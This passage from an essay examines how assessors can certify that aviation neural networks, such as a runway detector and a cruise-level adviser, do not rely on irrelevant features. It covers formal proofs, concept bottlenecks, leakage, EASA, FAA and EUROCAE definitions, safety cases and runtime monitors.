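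The difficulty of a proof depends on the property as well as the network, so there is no single size limit. A tool may prove something about a large network for inputs near one photograph, yet be unable to prove independence for a much smaller network over all its inputs. In 2026, Feng and Stiller analyzed how hard it is to certify that a language model never reveals a secret for any prompt in a declared set. For general models, the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that some safe models have no short, easily checked proof of safety unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. They found an efficient method for a restricted design in which the model processes short stretches of text separately before a single attention step covers the whole prompt. With two such steps, the problem is again hard in the worst case. The efficient method does not cover ordinary language models,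 which have many such steps.

Even a complete check applies only to the exact computation tested. Feng and Stiller ran 48 combinations of model and secret on every prompt in a small set, once with prompts in batches and once with one prompt at a time. For one combination, the two runs gave different answers about whether any prompt revealed the secret. Rounding can differ between batched and single-prompt runs, so assessors need to check the program as it will run in service, or use a proof that accounts for rounding.

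A proof also covers only the property that someone specified. Cofer describes work with Liu and Osipychev on a neural network from Boeing that steers an aircraft away from others. They used a tool called Marabou to confirm that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. When they checked an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance, they found that the network did not turn the aircraft away. Marabou could search all the inputs covered by each property, but the engineers had to specify the case of an approaching aircraft themselves.

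### Removing inputs

Developers can also design a model so that forbidden content never reaches the part that makes the decision. Let *c* be a step that discards information, and *h* the rest of the model:

*F*(*x*) = *h*(*c*(*x*)).

If *c*(*x*) = *c*(*x′*), the outputs are the same, whatever *h* does. This proves independence without a solver, for a network of any size. The difficulty is working out what *c*(*x*) still contains.

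Deleting a column from a table is the simplest case. Urban and colleagues point out that a credit model without access to race may still use an applicant's ZIP code as a proxy for it, or a first name as a proxy for gender. Deletion proves that the model does not use the race column, but the model can still treat groups differently. Deletion can also remove something the task needs. In another of their examples, a lender intends age to matter above a threshold but not below it, so the developers can't just delete age.

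Developers might convert photographs to greyscale, so that two pictures with the same grey values always get the same output. This removes the ratio of blue to green in the ninth column. But if the camera's tint also makes that column slightly darker, the greyscale picture still contains a trace of the tint. Similarly, cropping the edges of the X-rays in the pneumonia study would not have hidden the hospital, because most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify it.

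### Models that must use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a more ambitious version of the same design. One network scores the picture on a list of human-named concepts, such as "threshold stripes visible" or "paved surface". Another makes the decision from those scores alone. With twelve yes-or-no concepts, the second network has only 4,096 possible inputs, so the assessors can try all of them and learn exactly how it uses each concept.

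However, the first network still receives the whole picture, so its stripe detection might depend on the camera's tint. A complete check of the second network would not reveal this. The assessors have moved the problem from finding the runway to finding the stripes, where it may be easier to test but is not solved.

Information can also pass through the scores themselves, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose the first network computes

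stripe score = 0.90 × (stripes visible) + 0.02 × (tint present).

The possible scores are 0, 0.02, 0.90 and 0.92. Anyone who counts a score above 0.5 as "stripes visible" will find the concept perfectly accurate. But the second network can distinguish 0.90 from 0.92, so it also receives information about the tint. If developers train both networks together to give the right final answer, and the tint helps predict that answer in the training data, training rewards the first network for including the tint in its score.

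A very small input can carry unlisted information, as the race predictions from four-by-four-pixel X-rays showed. A list of a dozen finely graded scores can hold a comparable amount.

Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the leak in the example, but a tint could still push a borderline score over the threshold. Rounding also limits what the model can do. Placing the four edges of a box to the nearest two pixels in a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image takes about 36 yes-or-no answers. A runway detector therefore needs either numerical concepts, whose last digits can carry other information, or many yes-or-no concepts.

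### A cruise-level adviser and a runway detector

All these methods work better when a model takes a few numbers as input. One candidate for them is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. The company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The company and the agency agreed on a method for showing compliance, which the agency recorded in an approved Issue Paper, a document for settling new certification questions case by case.

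This is a useful precedent, but it does not show that anyone proved the network doesn't rely on irrelevant features. Collins and the agency chose the function because a failure would have little effect on safety and the pilot makes the decision. The function falls under Level D. According to Cofer's slides, testing at that level shows that software meets its requirements and involves "nothing related to unintended function".

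Cofer argues that engineers might be able to show that simple networks have no unintended behaviour, even in more critical roles. He uses "simple" to mean that a network has a small number of well-defined numerical inputs with known limits, "not images". The evidence could come from formal proof, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing.

Suppose a cruise-level network reads only six numbers, all permitted, including the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the wind. It can't respond to the colour of the runway or the make of a camera, because it receives neither. Its remaining faults would be in how it uses the permitted inputs, such as a sudden jump in its output at one particular weight.

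The assessors could search for those directly. If they scale each of the six inputs from 0 to 1 and test 21 evenly spaced values of each, there are 21⁶ combinations, or about 86 million, which a computer can run easily. The older algorithm can supply the expected answers. Every possible input is within 0.025 of a tested point in each of the six values. If a proof shows that the recommendation never changes by more than 1,000 feet per unit of any input, then the recommendation at an untested point differs from the one at the nearest tested point by at most 6 × 0.025 × 1,000 = 150 feet.

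This shortcut does not work for the runway detector, because there are far too many possible photographs to cover with a grid. The developers also cannot remove the irrelevant inputs, because each pixel may show the runway in one photograph and something irrelevant in the next.

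## How standards and safety cases word the claim

The runway detector's assessors must state their results as a claim that a regulator will accept. Regulators and standards bodies are still drafting the rules for such claims. The drafts tend to name the absence of unintended behaviour as a goal but require something weaker from the applicant, usually evidence of good performance within a declared domain and protection against the remaining risk.

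Safety standards require more protection when a failure could do more harm. Aviation standards grade software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor).

### EASA's definitions

The most detailed European text is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is guidance, not law, and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA wants assurance that "unintended behaviour" is absent, which it defines as "Unexpected operations of a system in ways contrary to intended functionality."

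EASA's definition is narrower than the idea in DO-178C, where any behaviour that no requirement specifies is a concern. Suppose the detector uses a camera's tint to help find the runway, and the box is still right. An engineer following DO-178C would want to know why the tint matters at all, but under EASA's definition the detector acts contrary to its intended function only when the tint leads to a wrong box.

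EASA also defines a "novelty" as data that lies "within the ODD according to the existing ODD parameters" (the ODD is the operational design domain) but would fall outside it if the domain were correctly described with "at least one new ODD parameter". An outlier falls outside the range of an existing parameter, so a simple program can catch it by checking each parameter against its range. A novelty passes every such check, and engineers can recognise it only after they have thought of the missing parameter.

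The tint may not be a novelty. If the airline wants the detector to work with that camera, tinted pictures belong in the domain, and adding a tint parameter would not exclude them. The fault is then in the detector, and EASA's term for a badly described domain does not cover that fault.

One of EASA's definitions does reach unlisted features. A model *f* is stable if small changes to the input produce only small changes in the output:

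‖*x′* − *x*‖ < *δ* ⇒ ‖*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)‖ < *ε*.

The formula applies to any kind of change smaller than *δ*. If the assessors proved it for every picture in the domain, they would cover all such changes, including a sufficiently faint tint. But current tools usually prove such properties around one picture at a time, and many nuisance features, such as a different rendering style, change a picture by far more than any *δ* these tools could handle.

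### What EASA asks for when the evidence falls short

EASA expects that applicants will sometimes be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough, so it asks them to decide whether they have sufficiently met the objectives for explaining the model and controlling its training, or whether the system needs a further layer of protection "to mitigate the residual risks to an acceptable level". That layer is meant to make unintended or unexplainable outputs as unlikely as practicable. EASA therefore asks applicants to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but does not require them to list everything the model might rely on.

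EASA's guidance defines residual risk as "the amount of risk remaining due to a partial coverage of some objectives". Taken literally, this means a team meeting every objective in full would have no residual risk, even if its detector relied on a tint that none of the objectives had led anyone to examine. Elsewhere, EASA softens this by asking for protection in proportion to "the residual risk/unknown", and a careful certifier should require applicants to address the unknown too.

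Binding rules are coming. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it says respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the European Union's AI Act. Under that section, providers of high-risk systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, which is again a standard of residual risk. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

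In June, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation where the human may be remote or absent. In September, EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that AI assurance means evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". It also suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment. Authorities have a reason to ask this only if they expect some unexpected behaviour to survive certification.

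### A joint standard that stops at Level C

EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American standards bodies, are drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. It would have the same role as DO-178C has for conventional software, but the two bodies have not published it. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. In August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's latest annual report also lists the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

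The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. Its approach aims "to limit development errors and unintended behaviors at the system level", whereas aviation's rule for conventional software refers to confidence that they are absent. The slides also equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", so an applicant would mostly have to show that errors stay below an agreed level.

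The draft restricts where anyone may rely on this. Applicants must still assess what a failure of the function could do, and they can't use the standard if that assessment puts the function above Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not yet agreed on initial guidance for Levels A and B. They also quote EASA as saying it will at first accept only applications with no machine-learning parts at those levels.

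### Intended by definition

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, has been approving individual projects before writing general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has used meetings with industry to set out working definitions for trained models. Intended behaviour is "the output of a model for inputs within its operational design domain", and unintended behaviour is "the output of a model when the input is outside the operational design domain".

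These definitions are easy to apply, because an engineer only has to check whether the input was inside the domain. They make sense for a model whose developers have covered the whole domain with data, which is another thing the FAA asks for. But consider what happens to the tinted picture:

1. The domain specifies distance, angle, weather and runway markings. The picture satisfies all of them, so it is inside the domain.
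2. The detector relies on the tint and puts the box in the wrong place.
3. The input was inside the domain, so the wrong box counts as intended behaviour.

Despite its name, the category therefore excludes reliance on an unlisted feature. The assessors could avoid this result by adding "no tint" to the domain, but only after someone had thought of tints.

The FAA would not have to accept the wrong box, because its vocabulary also includes a model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to input changes. Applicants have to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The wrong box would count as an error, but an error measurement includes it only if the test data contain tinted pictures, and a sensitivity measurement reveals it only if someone changes the tint. The claim "The detector shows no unintended behaviour within its operational design domain" is uninformative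 because it is true of every detector, however bad. Under the FAA's definition, unintended behaviour can occur only outside that domain.

### Harmless extras

A report that the FAA sponsored offers a definition closer to the certifier's concern. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried out an approach named Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards. The researchers come mainly from GE, and the report is not FAA policy. The approach asks an applicant to establish three properties:

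- Intent: the written description of the system's behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from it.
- Correctness: the system does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the description does not require "has no unacceptable impact".

Innocuity replaces "and nothing else" with "and nothing else that does harm". A detector could rely on a tint and still qualify if that reliance could never cause an unacceptable result. This seems a more reasonable demand for a trained network, which almost always responds slightly to something irrelevant.

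Paul and colleagues worked with an imagined Level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system combines the three estimates and steers. For the network, they used an existing small model trained on about 179,000 simulated images.

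Parts of the network could not be traced to requirements, so the argument for innocuity was indirect. Engineers identify every condition in which the network could contribute to an unacceptable result, then address each one through requirements either on the network and its input filter or on the equipment that receives its output. If they have identified and addressed every such condition, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable result.

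The reasoning is valid, but its first step also requires a complete list. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified all possible failure conditions. One of their sample requirements has the same limit, because the training data need to exercise only "all known" variations in the input that can affect the output, other than deliberate attacks. Their data also come from one simulated runway, so no test on those data could show whether the network relies on something peculiar to that runway.

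Even so, the argument improves on a list of nuisance features, because a failure condition can describe an effect without its cause. The network outputs a distance and an angle, which fail mainly by being missing or misleading. Engineers can plan for a misleading distance without knowing whether a tint, a tyre mark or a shadow caused it. Paul and colleagues accept that a network may produce a wrong output for a normal input unlike anything in its training. Their scheme classes this as a failure condition, unlike the FAA's working vocabulary. They say that requirements on the network can't control it and that equipment further along may have to catch it.

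In the example, the flight management system announces a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This rule would catch a tint in one camera only if the other two estimates also differed from each other. If the three subsystems run copies of the same network and their cameras all capture the same misleading patch of paint, they may all give the same wrong answer, and the system will not announce a failure.

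### Unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448 (2022), a standard for car makers, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, using methods such as long road trials and randomised simulation. They then have to argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion set beforehand, but they don't have to show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

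ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. It calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that errors and weaknesses in the AI system do not create an unreasonable risk, and for continued attention to the system after release.

Both documents treat residual risk as something to reduce and justify, which suits unlisted features fairly well. But testing a known scenario may not reveal which features a detector relies on. For example, a developer could mark the scenario of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk as covered after some successful tests, without learning that the detector relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The acceptance criterion helps only if the trials include enough cases where that reliance causes a miss.

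### Recording the doubt in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Unlike a list of passed tests, it gives assessors a place to write down what they don't know.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a demanding standard for such arguments, called indefeasibility. Decision-makers must be confident that they have considered all credible doubts, so that no credible new information would change their decision. The idea comes from philosophers of knowledge, who noticed that a person can have good reasons for a true belief and still be right only by luck. Bloomfield and Rushby call reasons to doubt a claim "defeaters" and want assessors to look for them actively, since people who build a safety case tend to notice what supports it.

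Their method also brings hidden assumptions into view. When an argument splits a claim into parts, it needs a separate side-claim that the parts are sufficient. For the runway detector, the split would look like this:

- Claim: the detector relies on nothing irrelevant.
- Parts: it is invariant to rain, to haze, to brightness, and so on through the twelve attributes.
- Side-claim: no other nuisance feature affects its output.

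The 240,000 comparisons support the parts but not the side-claim, and the medical imaging cases provide a credible defeater for the side-claim. The argument therefore fails the indefeasibility standard. The standard counts only credible defeaters, because otherwise no argument could meet it. An assessor may dismiss the idea that the detector responds to the pilot's birthday, because the birthday never reaches the camera, but can't dismiss a camera tint on those grounds.

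Bloomfield and Rushby accept that assessors will not be able to resolve every doubt, and that they may judge the risk from the remaining doubts acceptable or unavoidable. The assessors must make that judgement deliberately and record it in the case. For the detector, they might record that unlisted features could mislead it, that a wrong box could put the position estimate off by hundreds of metres, and that random tests have put a stated bound on the rate of failures from all causes. They would then record what else limits the damage.

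### What operators can do about it

Four kinds of measure can limit harm from a feature that nobody has identified.

Limits on use can exclude untested features that nobody has named. If the certificate allows only the tested camera model at the tested airports, it excludes the tints of other cameras and the paint of other runways. These limits make the product less useful, and they don't prevent every change, since lenses age and airports repaint their runways.

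A runtime monitor that compares each input parameter with its permitted range misses features that aren't on the list of parameters. For those features, checking the output against another source, such as a position from satellite navigation, works better because a large disagreement reveals a wrong answer whatever the cause. EASA's suggested measures include monitoring the output and having a traditional backup system take over if something looks wrong. EASA adds that the safety assessment may need to require these protections to be independent of the network.

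A backup channel is worth having if it fails independently of the main one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two detectors fails on 1 picture in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together on 1 picture in a million. But if a feature that misleads both appears in 1 picture in 10,000, they fail together at least 100 times as often. Two networks trained on the same photographs are more likely to share such a weakness than a network and a satellite receiver, which has other faults but can't be misled by runway paint.

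Engineers add unlisted features to the list through reports from service. If crews report every disagreement between the detector and the backup, and the system stores the pictures, engineers can look for what the pictures share. Under EASA's procedure for novelties, engineers can similarly update the domain after analysing one. But this method relies on failures that have already happened, so it suits frequent, mild failures and is a poor way to discover a feature that causes one crash.

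### Whether this is enough

For low-criticality functions, regulators have in effect accepted testing without knowing every feature the network relies on. The FAA's agreement on the cruise-level adviser does this at Level D, and the joint standard would allow something similar up to Level C. The reasoning is sound where the worst outcome is tolerable, because the certifier then needs to know only that errors are infrequent and that someone or something will notice them. Aviation guidance aims to keep failures of Level C severity to about 1 in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that random testing can feasibly check.

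At Level A, the corresponding figure is 1 in a billion hours, which testing cannot demonstrate. Supporters of a mitigated design would answer that the network doesn't have to meet the target alone. Paul and colleagues argue similarly for their Level A system, which relies on other equipment to catch the network's mistakes. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower the assurance level merely because a network is one part of a larger system.

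The disagreement depends on how much the surrounding equipment can do without the network. If an independent, conventionally verified channel can detect every dangerous error in time and land the aircraft safely, a certifier can tolerate an unexplained network but may reasonably ask why it is needed. If the network is there because no conventional system can do the job, such as landing at an airport without radio guidance after both pilots are incapacitated, nothing independent can catch its errors. An error caused by an unlisted feature could then be catastrophic, and present methods don't reduce the doubt about such features enough. EASA's and the committee's decision to stop short of Levels A and B therefore looks right for now, at least for networks that take photographs as input.

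### Two claims for the runway detector

With these documents in hand, the assessors might still be tempted to write:

> Testing has shown that the detector responds only to the runway and is free of unintended behaviour throughout its operational design domain.

The first half of the claim depends on the side-claim that nobody can support. The second half is either unproven or, under the FAA's working vocabulary, has no content. The word "throughout" also covers combinations of conditions that the assessors never tested.

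If they drew the 2,000 base images independently and at random from recorded approaches, the evidence supports this instead:

> We tested the identified version of the detector on 2,000 images from approaches at the listed airports with the listed camera. Changing any one of twelve listed attributes by the listed amounts never made the detector miss the runway or move an edge of the box by more than two pixels. With 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of images from the same conditions would fail these tests. We did not test other features, and the detector may rely on some of them. We therefore recommend approval only for the listed airports and camera, with an independent check on position and mandatory reporting of every disagreement.

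An applicant would most like to delete the last two sentences. The recommendation also describes protections that the assessors would have to test separately, since invariance tests on the detector don't show whether the position check works.

If an engineer later discovered that the detector relies on a camera tint, the first claim would be false. The second would still be true, and the engineer would know which of that claim's conditions to examine first. If the team retrained the detector in response, the second claim would no longer apply.
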